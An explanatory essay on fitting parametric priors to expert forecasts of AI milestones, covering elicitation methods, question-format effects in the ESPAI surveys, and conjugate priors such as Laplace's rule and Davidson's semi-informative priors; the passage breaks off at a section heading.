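# Parametric priors for expert forecasts of AI capability progress

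## What does it mean to write a forecast of AI progress as a prior?

A forecast of AI progress is usually a short list of numbers. For a milestone such as software doing all of a company's programming, a researcher gives the years by which she thinks it is 10%, 50% and 90% likely to have happened. *Elicitation* is the procedure that turns her belief into these numbers. Anyone who wants to average her answers with other people's, or revise them when evidence comes in, needs a probability for every year, not only those three, and so has to draw a curve through the numbers. Most analysts use one of a few standard formulas for the curve, such as the gamma, lognormal or beta. Experts rarely choose the formula and often never see it.

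The best-known collection of such forecasts is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research project AI Impacts has run among AI researchers since 2016. It asks about two main milestones. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and full automation of labor (FAOL) is reached when the same holds for every occupation. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports that researchers in the 2023 round gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The latest round dates from December 2024, but AI Impacts published it only in September 2026. Its 50% dates are 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for FAOL, according to a Hungarian press report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

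### Three numbers, many curves

On 31 December 2025, the forecaster Eli Lifland gave an AI milestone a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085 in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which announced a model of when AI will automate AI research. His median fits the milestone "Automated Coder", which *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Lifland has since moved to earlier dates, but the old forecast is still a useful example because it is so lopsided, with five years between the 10% and 50% dates and more than fifty between the 50% and 90% dates.

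Each of Lifland's dates is a *quantile*, the value below which a stated share of the probability lies; mid-2027 is his 10% quantile. A *cumulative curve* gives, for every date, the probability that the Automated Coder has arrived by then, and his answers are three points on such a curve. They put 10% of the probability before mid-2027, 40% between mid-2027 and mid-2032, another 40% between mid-2032 and 2085, and the last 10% later still. Infinitely many curves fit these points, because the answers don't determine how the probability is distributed within each interval. If the 40% after mid-2032 is spread evenly, the chance of arrival by the start of 2040 is 56%. That chance is close to 90% if nearly all of the 40% falls in 2033, and barely above 50% if nearly all of it falls in 2084. The quantiles constrain the mean date even less, since moving the last 10% from 2090 to 3090 shifts the mean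 by a century without changing any of the three quantiles.

The *density* is the slope of the cumulative curve, measured in probability per year. With the even spread, it is 8% a year up to mid-2032 and 0.8% a year afterwards. The *hazard rate* is the density divided by the probability that the event has not happened yet. It gives the chance per unit of time that the event happens now, given that it has not happened already. In mid-2032, with half the probability left, the hazard rate for an Automated Coder would suddenly drop from 16% a year to 1.5%. Such a sudden drop is implausible, which is one reason analysts prefer smooth formulas to straight segments.

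A *parametric family* is a set of distributions that share one formula and differ only in a few numbers, the parameters. For waiting times the simplest is the exponential family,

F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/m),

where t is the number of years waited and the one parameter, m, is the median wait. Its hazard rate never changes. Set m to 6.5 years, counted from the start of 2026, and the curve runs through Lifland's 50% point. It then reaches 10% in December 2026, half a year early, and 90% in 2047, nearly four decades early. For dates after 2085 it leaves a chance of about 1 in 540, where Lifland left 1 in 10. One parameter buys one point. Two parameters buy two, and Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, makes this complaint about the gamma curve that earlier ESPAI analyses used: it can match two of a respondent's three answers exactly, but in general not all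 three.

Formulas differ most in the chances they give to long waits. A formula has a *heavy tail* if the chance of waiting longer than a given time falls more slowly than any exponential curve as that time increases. Suppose two forecasters both give a 10% chance that a milestone takes more than 60 years and a 5% chance that it takes more than 120. If the first forecaster's remaining chance halves with every further 60 years, 0.08% is left after 480 years. If the second's halves each time the total wait doubles, which is a power-law tail, 1.25% is left, about sixteen times as much.

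A *prior* and a *posterior* are probability distributions before and after taking a given body of evidence into account. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of a value is proportional to its prior probability times its likelihood, which is how probable the evidence would be if that value were the true one. For example, the evaluation organisation METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it completes with a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled human would take. An expert thinks this horizon is equally likely to double every 4 months or every 5.5. New measurements arrive that are twice as probable if the doubling time is 4 months, so her posterior is two thirds for 4 months and one third for 5.5. A milestone ten doublings away would come after 40 months or after 55. Her *predictive distribution*, the distribution of the outcome itself after averaging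 over uncertainty about the parameters, therefore puts two thirds on 40 months and one third on 55.

A bare forecast is therefore not quite a prior. *Prior knowledge elicitation* (Mikkola, Martin and colleagues, 2021), a review of the statistical literature, distinguishes eliciting a prior, which belongs to a model with a likelihood, from eliciting a distribution that stands alone and serves a decision. Lifland's three numbers stand alone, and they don't determine how to update on even the simplest evidence, that nothing has happened. If mid-2027 passes without an Automated Coder, the first 10% of the probability drops out, the rest scales up, and the new median is where the old curve reached 55%. That point is early 2039 with the even spread and 2033 with the packed one.

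### Dates, chances, scores and rates

Lifland forecast an *arrival date*. ESPAI asks half of its respondents for dates too, and asks the other half for the *chance of arrival by a date*. For HLMI in 2023 the median answers to that version, as Adamczewski tabulates them, were 10% within ten years, 30% within twenty and 50% within forty. On paper the two questions are two ways to read one cumulative curve, across from a probability to a year or up from a year to a probability. (People do not in fact answer them alike.)

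Other forecasts give a *score on a future date*. A spring 2026 survey, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, asked for the longest time horizon at 80% success that any model would reach by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours, compared with 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The same panel also forecast an arrival date on this scale. The median expert put a 50% chance on eight-hour tasks at 80% success by 2030, while the median superforecaster put the same chance on 2028 and the median member of the public on 2037. A third kind of forecast gives a *growth rate*. In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo and Lifland cut their median estimates of the time horizon's present doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months respectively.

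These quantities have different ranges, which rules out some formulas. A probability or a percentage score on a benchmark must lie between 0% and 100%. A time horizon is positive and has no upper limit. A growth rate can be negative. An arrival date cannot be in the past but can be arbitrarily far in the future. The milestone may also never arrive, but the usual waiting-time distributions exclude this possibility because their cumulative probability eventually approaches 100%.

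An analyst also cannot infer a person's view of one quantity directly from their view of another. Someone may expect HLMI late because she expects slow benchmark progress, or because she thinks benchmarks are a poor proxy for HLMI. Epoch AI's *how well did forecasters predict 2025 ai progress* identifies this second reason as a crucial difference between Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has publicly argued for timelines of several decades.

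### Where the formula enters

Analysts use a parametric family in three places in this work. One is in smoothing survey answers. Before Adamczewski's reanalysis, ESPAI's analysts fitted a gamma curve to each respondent's three pairs of year and probability, then averaged the curves. The respondents had typed numbers into text fields and never saw the result. Adamczewski asks why anyone should fit a curve at all, and grants that the raw answers may be better for a single question. But to compare answers across questions or survey rounds, an analyst needs probabilities for years that respondents weren't asked about. The fixed-years version of the survey asked about HLMI at 10, 20 and 40 years but about FAOL at 10, 20 and 50, and the calendar years move forward with each new round.

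Another use is to set a rule for updating. If the prior's family suits the likelihood, the posterior belongs to the same family (the prior is then called *conjugate*), and an update only changes the parameters. The third use is in simulation. Monte Carlo simulation runs the AI Futures Model many times with different input values, so each uncertain input needs a distribution to draw from. The AI Futures Project says it bases only some of these values on data and the rest on intuitive guesses. The spread of those guesses matters as well as their middle. The project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* warns that setting every parameter to its median can give a date that differs significantly from the median date of the simulations.

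Analysts like tractable families because a busy expert's two answers are enough to set two parameters. Mikkola and colleagues argue that eliciting fewer numbers usually means less strain on the expert and less computation. A closed formula also gives any quantile at once, and when every respondent has a curve, it is easy to average a thousand of them year by year. The analyst gets these advantages and also chooses the family, which, as the same review observes, is not a result of the elicitation.

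### A faithful record and a good belief

How good a curve is depends on whether the analyst wants to record what an expert believes or to state what one ought to believe given the evidence. People often confuse these aims. Adamczewski refers to both when he allows that an analyst might impose a normal (bell-shaped) curve on answers that do not fit it, if there is strong reason to hold that experts think "or ought to think" of the quantity as a sum of many small independent contributions. He knows of no comparable argument for any family of curves for AI dates, and notes that the earlier analysts never gave one for the gamma.

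If the aim is to record what the expert believes, Adamczewski's minimum requirement is that the curve pass through the points she gave. But an expert's numbers are imprecise, and Mikkola and colleagues repeat an older textbook's advice to ask for more numbers than the formula needs and accept a compromise, which may represent her better than an exact fit. That seems reasonable for someone who rounds to the nearest decade, but it doesn't justify the exponential curve above, which turns Lifland's 1 in 10 into 1 in 540. A record is also hard to check, since nobody can look up what an expert truly believes. Mikkola and colleagues suggest training people on data from a known distribution, then testing whether the method recovers it.

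Fitting a forecast exactly does little to guarantee a good belief. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all thought by November 2026 that a "Superhuman AI Researcher", a more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder, would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a deliberate slowdown. A curve through the three numbers Lifland gave the previous December still matches them exactly, but it no longer describes what he believes.

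An analyst may also deliberately depart from the expert's forecast. People find tiny probabilities hard to judge, so it can be reasonable to give the forecast a fatter tail than the expert's answers imply. Mikkola and colleagues warn that too thin a tail can bring the prior into conflict with the data, while too thick a tail can outweigh what the expert got right. A forecast altered in this way is the analyst's own and should be published under the analyst's name.

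### An unknown slope and an unknown shape

Steady exponential growth in the time horizon is a straight line when plotted against date on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling takes up the same height. A forecaster may not know how steep the line is. This is *parameter uncertainty*, here about the doubling time, and more measurements normally reduce it. She may also have *structural uncertainty*, which is doubt about which model is right, including whether the trend is a straight line at all.

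Suppose the next doubling takes 4 months. If every doubling takes the same time, ten of them take 40 months. If each takes 10% less time than the one before, ten take 26 months, and the horizon becomes infinite by month 40. If each takes 10% longer, ten take 64 months. The first two doublings take about eight months in all three cases, and the speeding-up and slowing-down trends are each within two weeks of the constant one at that point, so forecasters can hardly distinguish the trends from early data.

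The AI Futures Project points out that the trend could bend down, because growth in computing power and investment may slow, or up, because AI may speed up AI research. It also argues that the trend must at some point go to infinity, because AI systems will eventually outperform humans at tasks of every length. Others are not persuaded, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that people disagree strongly about how far the trend should curve upwards, which can lead to vastly different predictions.

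Bayesian updating cannot recover a trend shape that the prior excludes. A prior over slopes alone gives every bent trend zero probability, and Bayes' rule keeps it at zero, so even data that fit a straight line badly only shift belief from one straight line to another. An analyst can add a parameter for the bend, as the AI Futures Model does, but other doubts about the model's structure remain outside the prior. Mikkola and colleagues propose asking the expert about such doubts directly, for example whether a linear model is adequate.

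Lifland adjusted the model's forecast by hand to account for what it left out. With his inputs, the model gave a median of late 2030 and a 90% quantile of 2062. He moved the median to mid-2032, mainly because of unknown limitations and mistakes in the model and possible shortages of data, and he moved the 90% quantile to 2085. A good part of the long tail in his forecast therefore seems to come from distrust of the model. Later evidence instead suggested faster progress than expected. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues inferred from a METR report that AI was already speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7. Even their most aggressive model-based distribution, less than three months old, had given this a probability below 4%. They looked for the fault in both the parameter values and the model's structure but reached no firm conclusion.

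## How are experts asked, and how much does the question change the answer?

Lifland decides which numbers to publish in his own forecasts, but most experts whose beliefs end up in a prior answer someone else's questions. Their answers can depend on whether the question names a year and asks for a probability, or names a probability and asks for a year. In ESPAI's 2023 round, the typical 50% date for HLMI was 20 years away with one question and 40 with the other. This suggests that experts don't have a complete cumulative curve in mind, since both questions would then give the same date.

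### Bounds, bets and chips

In the *fixed-interval* method, the analyst sets the values and asks the expert for probabilities. Mikkola and colleagues describe a version in which the analyst first asks for the lowest, highest and most likely values, and then for five probabilities, such as the chance that the truth lies between the lowest value and the most likely one. The analyst then picks the curve that best matches these probabilities, by default a beta curve running from the expert's lowest value to the highest. This suits a benchmark score, which has natural bounds. For an arrival date, the expert has to name a latest year, and the beta curve gives zero probability to any later date.

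In the *variable-interval* method, the analyst sets the probabilities and asks the expert for the corresponding values, starting with the median. If she finds that hard, he can ask whether she would rather win a prize if the milestone arrives before 2040 or if it arrives in 2040 or later. If she prefers "before", he moves the year earlier until she has no preference, say at 2036, which is her median. He then asks her to suppose that the milestone arrives before 2036, and they split that period in the same way to find the lower quartile. Splitting the period from 2036 onwards gives the upper quartile. This is often called *bisection* because each answer divides a period into two equally likely parts. The expert never has to state a probability, but the method is slow to reach the tail. Successive cuts upwards from the median give the 75%, 87.5% and 93.75% points, and each one depends on all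 the answers before it.

The *histogram* method splits the range into equal bins and asks the expert for the probability of each. In its *roulette* version, the expert distributes chips among the bins; with twenty chips, each stands for 5%. People can do this with little training in probability, and a test with twelve subjects, cited by Mikkola and colleagues, found it feasible, valid and reliable. The method works poorly for a forecast as lopsided as Lifland's. With ten-year bins, more than half of his chips would go into the first. One-year bins would show the early years in enough detail, but he would have eight chips to spread over more than fifty bins between mid-2032 and 2085.

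Few experiments compare these methods directly. One with 103 judges, also cited by Mikkola and colleagues, found a "slight but consistent superiority" for asking for values rather than probabilities. Researchers agree more firmly on what to avoid. When a distribution is very skewed, people's estimates of its mean drift towards the median, and people are poor at estimating a variance or even explaining what one is. Beliefs about AI dates are very skewed, so a survey that asked for the "expected year" of HLMI would probably collect medians instead of means.

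### Asking about outcomes instead of parameters

An analyst who needs a prior over a quantity that nobody observes directly, such as the doubling time in a trend model, can ask an expert to forecast something observable and work backwards. Suppose the expert gives a 20% chance that the longest time horizon grows less than fourfold over the next year, 50% that it grows between fourfold and eightfold, and 30% that it grows more. Fourfold growth in a year means a doubling time of six months, and eightfold means four months. If growth is steady and the measurements are exact, her forecast implies a 20% chance that the doubling time is above six months, 50% that it is between four and six, and 30% that it is below four. Real measurements are noisy, though, and part of the spread in her forecast reflects that noise. If the analyst doesn't model it, his prior for the trend will be too wide.

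Hartmann, Agiashvili and colleagues (2020), in *Flexible Prior Elicitation via the Prior Predictive Distribution*, turn this into a general procedure:

1. The analyst chooses a model and a family of priors.
2. He divides the possible outcomes into categories and asks the expert for the probability of each.
3. He treats her answers as noisy readings of the probabilities that the model implies.
4. He searches for the prior parameters that make her answers most likely.
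5. He checks how closely the fitted model reproduces what she told him.

The check in the last step matters most for parametric priors. The procedure estimates a precision, α, which is high when the fitted model reproduces her answers well. For n categories it is approximately

α ≈ (n − 1) / (2 × KL),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the model's probabilities are from hers. If the best curve in the family implies 25%, 50% and 25% for three categories, and she said 24%, 50% and 26%, α is about 2,500. If she said 10%, 50% and 40%, it is about 9, and the analyst should suspect the family he chose.

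Hartmann and colleagues tried the procedure on five doctoral students in computer science, using a model of how boys grow. The students gave probabilities for heights at four ages, and separately tried to give priors for the model's parameters. All five were more comfortable with heights. For the one student whose results appear in the paper's main text, the answers about heights implied a height of 162.8 cm around the teenage growth spurt, compared with 162.9 cm in an earlier fit to real data, while the direct answer was 129.1 cm. The direct answer was closer on one of the growth-rate parameters. Five students is a tiny sample, and they had all seen plenty of boys at various ages. Nobody has comparable experience of AI systems that can work unaided for a month, so the advantage of asking about observable quantities may shrink for milestones far beyond present systems.

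### Showing the expert her curve

In the variable-interval procedure that Mikkola and colleagues describe, the analyst shows the fitted curve to the expert, who can then change her original answers. This feedback stage lets her object to assumptions she never made. Lifland, for example, would presumably object to the thin tail of the exponential curve through his median.

Feedback also catches clear mistakes. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, report on a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers that used ESPAI's two formats. They had to discard twelve responses in which the chance of arrival failed to rise with time, as a cumulative probability should. An interface that drew the curve as respondents typed would have shown them the problem. ESPAI's 2023 respondents typed into plain text fields and saw no such curve.

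Mikkola and colleagues warn that an expert's feedback on her elicited prior may suffer from the same biases as the prior itself. A smooth curve looks authoritative, so she may accept a tail she has never thought about. It probably helps to describe the curve's consequences in words ("this gives a 3% chance of arrival after 2100") and to show her more than one curve that fits her answers.

Two established protocols check experts' judgements in different ways. The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) offers most of the methods above, including quartiles and roulette, within a structured interview. When there are several experts, they discuss their opinions and agree on joint judgements, and the analyst fits a single distribution to these. Roger Cooke's *classical model* keeps the experts' answers separate and tests the experts with *seed questions*, whose answers the analyst knows or can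 soon find out, mixed in with the questions of interest. It gives more weight to experts whose stated ranges are narrow and contain the truth about as often as they should.

The 2016 and 2019 surveys also asked about nearer milestones, which could serve as seed questions for AI forecasting. The 2016 respondents gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform professional testers on all Atari games by late 2033, and Zhang and colleagues count that milestone as met in March 2020. But taken together, the 2016 forecasts implied that about four of the milestones would be reached by the start of 2022, and only two were. Zhang and colleagues planned to score individual researchers as more milestones resolved, and to see whether accuracy was associated with any particular view of HLMI. A good score on milestones like Atari may not indicate accuracy about HLMI, however. In their 2019 sample, they found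 no significant correlation between how early a person expected the nearer milestones and how early the same person expected HLMI.

### The same milestone by date and by probability

The table shows the 2023 answers from both halves of ESPAI's sample, before any fitting, as given in Adamczewski's reanalysis. Each cell gives the median answer, with the 15th and 85th percentiles of the answers in brackets.

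| Question | HLMI (every task) | FAOL (every occupation) |
|---|---|---|
| Years until 10% likely | 5 (2 to 20) | 40 (10 to 100) |
| Years until 50% likely | 20 (7 to 50) | 70 (20 to 200) |
| Years until 90% likely | 50 (15 to 100) | 100 (35 to 500) |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% (0% to 50%) | 0% (0% to 10%) |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% (4% to 75%) | 2% (0% to 30%) |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% (10% to 95%) | not asked |
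| Chance within 50 years | not asked | 10% (0% to 60%) |

People who gave dates for HLMI put the 50% point at 20 years. People who gave probabilities put only 30% on that same year. Joining the median dates with straight lines gives a 77% chance by year 40, when the median stated probability was 50%. For FAOL, the dates imply about 23% by year 50, and the stated probability was 10%. (Nobody need have held the curve that joins the medians, but it gives a fair idea of the size of the gap.)

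The gap also appears for nearer milestones. For the automation of retail sales work, the median respondent who gave probabilities put the chance at 50% by 2043. Adamczewski shows that about 85% of the respondents who gave dates put the 50% point at 2043 or earlier. Zhang and colleagues describe timelines in the 2019 survey as 57% shorter when researchers gave dates, but the correct figure is 43%, because 0.57 is the size of a coefficient on a logarithmic scale. They also caution that none of their regression results remains significant after correction for the number of comparisons they made. This result alone would be weak evidence, but the 2016, 2019 and 2023 surveys all found a gap in the same direction.

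Why this happens is still an open question. Zhang and colleagues leave it to future research, along with which format gives better forecasts. Part of the reason may be that the formats allow different answers. People asked for probabilities can write 0%, and at least half of those asked about FAOL within ten years did so or came very close. If an analyst takes those zeros literally as a prior, no later evidence can change them under Bayes' rule. People asked for dates have no natural way to write "never", and some typed enormous numbers instead. The mean answer for the 90% date of HLMI was about 457,000 years, compared with a median of 50.

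The formats also give the analyst information about different parts of the curve. Questions that ask for dates locate the 90% point, however far away the expert thinks it is. Questions that ask for probabilities stop at 40 or 50 years, and the median answers leave half of the probability for HLMI and 90% for FAOL after the last year asked about. The shape of the fitted curve beyond that year therefore depends mostly on the analyst's choices.

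### Tasks, occupations and shares of a panel

The gap between the table's two columns is larger: the median 50% date is 20 years away for HLMI and 70 for FAOL. FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI, or at most shortly afterwards, because if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see which occupation could be left. Adamczewski notes that the questions differ in more than their definitions. Only the HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues without major disruption, and the FAOL question follows a series of questions about particular jobs. Someone who has just thought hard about surgeons may well give a later date for all occupations than someone asked directly about "every task" gives for HLMI.

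Readers mostly hear about the earlier dates, which are those for HLMI. Among twenty papers that cited the 2023 survey, Adamczewski found seven that reported a figure for either milestone. Six gave only HLMI, and one gave both HLMI and FAOL.

Changing the definition of a milestone doesn't always move forecasts in the expected direction. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked new respondents about an easier milestone than ESPAI's: machines that do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median worker. The combined 50% date was 2060, compared with 2058 for the harder milestone in 2016. Researchers might have grown more pessimistic by just enough to offset the easier definition. It seems at least as likely that many respondents answered a vaguer question about when AI will be roughly as good as people.

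Wording can also change what experts are estimating. The Forecasting Research Institute runs LEAP, a monthly panel of more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) and 1,400 members of the public. An early question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and asked what share of the panel would say in December 2030 that events had come closest to each. The average expert answered 23% for the rapid scenario. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, but changed its wording after readers objected. A panellist who is 99% sure that 30% of the panel will pick a scenario gives the same answer as one who is 51% sure, so the scenario's probability can't be recovered from these shares. Because the answers are forecasts of a vote, using them as probabilities in a prior would be a mistake whichever curve an analyst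 chose.

### What the gaps mean for a prior

Analysts often say that a fitted prior represents the expert. If an expert has a definite belief and each question measures it with some error, it makes sense to combine the question formats, as one would average the readings from two thermometers. ESPAI's analysts do pool the date answers with the probability answers. Adamczewski goes further and pools HLMI with FAOL. He argues that science routinely combines partly dissimilar things, and that the survey can't produce useful results otherwise.

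The other possibility is that most respondents have no such belief until someone asks, and then make up a number from whatever the question brings to mind. Adamczewski allows that a purist might therefore call expert opinion "undefined or unstable". Mikkola and colleagues repeat a similar worry from the elicitation literature, that most people can't express what they know as probabilities but will give probabilities if asked, sometimes after very superficial thought. If respondents do make up their numbers, the prior has no hidden curve to match, and pooling the formats averages reactions to two questionnaires.

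ESPAI can't settle this, because each respondent saw a milestone in only one format. The gap is therefore between groups and doesn't prove that any one person is inconsistent. A better test would ask each person both questions, point out where the answers conflict and let the person resolve it. If most people settled on a stable curve after a few minutes' reflection, that curve could reasonably be taken to represent their views.

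Until someone does this, the safest claim is only that the prior reproduces an expert's answers to a particular question. For HLMI in 2023, the other format would have doubled the time to the median, so it matters little if a formula misses an expert's stated median by a year or two. An analyst using the survey as a prior could build one version from the dates and another from the probabilities, then check whether the conclusion depends on which version is used.

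### Asking the same researchers again

A belief worth recording should also persist when the expert is asked again later. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues contacted all 352 respondents from 2016 and could match 49 of them to their earlier responses. Each of the 49 answered the original HLMI question in the same format as before.

Among the 27 researchers who gave dates, the median answers in 2016 were 17, 47 and 97 years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. In 2019 they were 20, 40 and 100 years. In calendar terms, the 50% date moved from 2063 to 2059, and the 10% date from 2033 to 2039. A test on the raw answers found no sign of a systematic shift (p = 0.86). The 22 who gave probabilities had median answers of 2%, 10% and 22% for 10, 20 and 40 years in 2016. In 2019 their medians were 1%, 4% and 10%, about half as high, although unchanged beliefs would have given slightly higher numbers because each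 period ended three years later. For this group the test did suggest a shift (p = 0.03). Whether these researchers had come to expect slower progress therefore depends on the question format, though with groups this small the difference between formats may be due to chance. Combining the formats, Zhang and colleagues put the panel's 50% date at 2062 in 2016 and 2076 in 2019, a change that is not statistically significant.

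Individual forecasts can change a lot even when the median stays steady. For some of the nearer milestones, only one returning researcher answered in a given format, so the published tables show that person's actual replies. One, asked when AI would match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition, answered 100, 200 and 300 years in 2016 but 2, 5 and 10 years in 2019. Another, asked when AI would write a *New York Times* bestseller, went from 20, 50 and 100 years to 20, 70 and 120. The question had changed from when a milestone would be feasible to when someone would achieve it and make it public. That change should, if anything, push dates later, so it can't explain the much shorter Putnam forecast.

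That collapse might be a sensible response to three years of progress, or the 2016 answer might never have meant much. Mikkola and colleagues treat reliability, which is getting the same prior from repeated elicitation, and responsiveness, which is getting a different one when beliefs change, as separate goals for an elicitation method. Asking again after three years can't separate the two. Asking again after two or three weeks, before much news had come in, would measure reliability alone, so an analyst could learn how much of an expert's stated 10% or 90% date is noise before choosing a curve to fit to it.

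## Can a conjugate prior express a belief about when an AI milestone will arrive?

A conjugate prior specifies how to update a forecast when another year passes without the milestone, which three quantiles alone do not. It is paired with a model of how the milestone arrives, and the update is a single addition. In the standard model, each year of research independently has the same unknown probability p of producing the milestone.

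### Laplace's rule

The usual prior for an unknown chance is the beta distribution. It has two parameters, α and β, and its density is proportional to

p^(α−1) × (1−p)^(β−1).

For any given p, the probability of n failures in a row is (1−p)^n. Bayes' rule multiplies the two expressions, which gives

p^(α−1) × (1−p)^(β+n−1).

The posterior after n failures is another beta distribution, with β + n in place of β. The prior is conjugate because it and the likelihood are both made up of powers of p and 1−p, so their product has the same form as the prior. The chance of success on the next trial is the mean of the new distribution, α/(α+β+n). Statisticians think of α as a number of *virtual successes* and β as a number of *virtual failures*, imaginary observations that count alongside the real ones.

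The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace set both parameters to 1, which makes every value of p equally likely at the start. After n failures and no success, the chance of success on the next trial is then 1/(n+2), a case of his *rule of succession*. Take artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human for no more money. Count the years of trying from 1956, when the field of AI began with a workshop at Dartmouth College. After 70 failures, the chance of ten more is

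71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81 = 71/81,

so the chance of AGI within ten years is 10/81, or about 12%.

Tom Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, finds two faults in this kind of calculation. First, it implies that in 1956 AGI had a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance of arriving within ten years. Ambitious projects rarely succeed that fast, and 70 failures only partly correct for the initial optimism. Second, the answer depends on the length of a trial. Switching from yearly to monthly trials raises the chance of AGI in the first ten years from 91% to 99%, and switching to two-year trials lowers it to 83%, although nothing about AI has changed.

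Trial length matters less as more years pass without AGI. After 70 years of failure, yearly trials give a 12.3% chance of AGI in the next ten years, and monthly trials give 12.5%. A commenter made the same point on a forum where the grant-maker Open Philanthropy had announced its report. Assuming no AGI before 2028, the commenter got 10.4% for the period up to 2036 with yearly trials and 10.2% with daily ones. Davidson agreed, but replied that trial length stops mattering only once Laplace's rule strongly implies that AGI should already have arrived.

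In a 2022 article for Epoch AI, Jaime Sevilla and Ege Erdil proposed a time-invariant version of the rule. It is what remains when the trials become infinitely short. If nothing has happened in T years, the chance that nothing happens in the next t years is

T/(T+t).

For T = 70 and t = 10, this gives a 12.5% chance of AGI. The rule no longer depends on anyone's choice of trial length, but it makes the excessive early optimism worse. When T is zero, it implies that AGI is certain to arrive within a day, so it gives no usable forecast at the start of research.

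### Davidson's four inputs

Davidson keeps the beta prior and lets the analyst choose four inputs:

- The *first-trial probability* is the chance of success on the first trial, α/(α+β). Laplace's rule sets it to 1/2.
- The number of virtual successes, α, controls how much each failure lowers the forecast.
- The *start time* is the date from which failures count as evidence.
- The *trial definition* is the amount of time or effort that makes up one attempt.

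With a first-trial probability of 1/N and v virtual successes, the chance of success on the next trial after n failures is 1/(N + n/v). If the first-trial probability is 1/100 and 100 years of failure follow, the chance for the next year falls to 1/200 with one virtual success, 1/110 with ten, and 1/1,100 with a tenth of one. Davidson thinks the drop to 1/110 is too small and drops as large as the one to 1/1,100 are much too large, and he prefers values of v between 0.5 and 1. One virtual success is also convenient because the median is then N − 1 trials away.

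The analyst can also keep trial length from changing the forecast by choosing a first-trial probability to match it. Suppose she thinks AGI had a 10% chance of arriving in the first 20 years. With one virtual success, that implies 180 virtual failures for yearly trials or 2,160 for monthly ones. After 70 years without AGI, both versions give a 3.8% chance that it arrives in the next ten years.

To choose the number, Davidson looks at how long comparable achievements took. He lists 11 ambitious goals that science and engineering reached, with a median of 75 years, and derives an optimistic value of 1/50 and a more cautious 1/300, since such a list leaves out the failures. The historical frequency of technologies that transformed work suggests a value below 1/130. Notable mathematical conjectures have about a 1/170 chance of resolution per year. He considers all these arguments fairly weak.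 His range is 1/1,000 to 1/100, and his central value is 1/300. (Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), an explainer, gives his best guess as 4%, but that is roughly the chance of AGI by 2036 that follows from 1/300.)

With a first-trial probability of 1/300 and one virtual success, the chance of AGI in the ten years after 70 failures is 10/(299 + 70 + 10) = 10/379, or 2.6%, compared with 12% under Laplace's rule. Davidson himself asked how likely AGI was by the end of 2036, given that it had not arrived by the end of 2020. Laplace's rule gives 20%, and his central value of 1/300 gives 4.2%. A first-trial probability of 1/1,000 gives 1.5%, and 1/100 gives 8.9%. The answer therefore depends most on the first-trial probability, for which he has little good evidence.

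The start time has a modest effect on the result if early years are weighted by technological progress. Counting failures only from 2000, when Davidson estimates that computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable, raises the result from 4.2% to 4.8%. One could instead start in 5000 BC, on the argument that people have tried to automate their work since then. Counting each of those years in full would give 0.22%. But technology advanced very slowly in antiquity, and if each year counts in proportion to technological progress, the seven thousand years before 1956 amount to 139 trials and the result is 3.1%.

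### A thin-tailed prior and a heavy-tailed forecast

The same model works without trials if we assume the milestone arrives at a constant unknown rate λ per year. For a given λ, the chance of waiting longer than t years is e^(−λt), which is the exponential curve. The conjugate prior for λ is the gamma distribution, whose density is proportional to λ^(a−1) × e^(−bλ). After t years without the milestone, we multiply this density by e^(−λt), which only changes b to b + t.

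The predictive distribution comes from averaging e^(−λt) over the prior:

S(t) = ∫ e^(−λt) × [b^a / Γ(a)] × λ^(a−1) × e^(−bλ) dλ = (b/(b+t))^a.

Here S(t) is the chance of waiting longer than t years, the integral runs over all positive λ, and b^a/Γ(a) is the constant that makes the prior integrate to one. The last step follows because the integrand is, up to a constant, a gamma density with b + t in place of b. The waiting time therefore has a *Lomax distribution*.

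The parameter a corresponds to virtual successes, and b to virtual failures measured in years. When a = 1, the Lomax curve agrees exactly with Davidson's yearly version at the end of each whole year. More generally, it is the limit of his framework as trials become shorter. (He lists the Lomax among the distributions he thinks the framework can't approximate, which must be a slip.) With a = 1 and T years of failure added, letting b shrink to zero gives Sevilla and Erdil's rule.

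A gamma prior has a thin tail, which makes high rates exponentially unlikely, but the forecast it produces has a power-law tail. This is because long waits come from rates close to zero, and a gamma prior with a small a leaves plenty of probability there. With a = 1 and b = 299, the median wait is 299 years and the chance of waiting more than 10,000 years is about 3%. An exponential distribution with the same median gives about 1 in 12 billion. Davidson's yearly version, with half a virtual success and the same first-trial probability, gives 12%.

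The mean of the Lomax distribution is b/(a−1) if a is above 1, and infinite otherwise. Davidson's preferred values of a, from 0.5 to 1, all imply an infinite expected wait, even though they give sensible probabilities for any given date. He counts the long tail as a strength, because AGI might take a very long time. So a tractable prior can express a long-tailed belief, at least when the analyst wants this kind of tail.

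### A hazard that cannot rise

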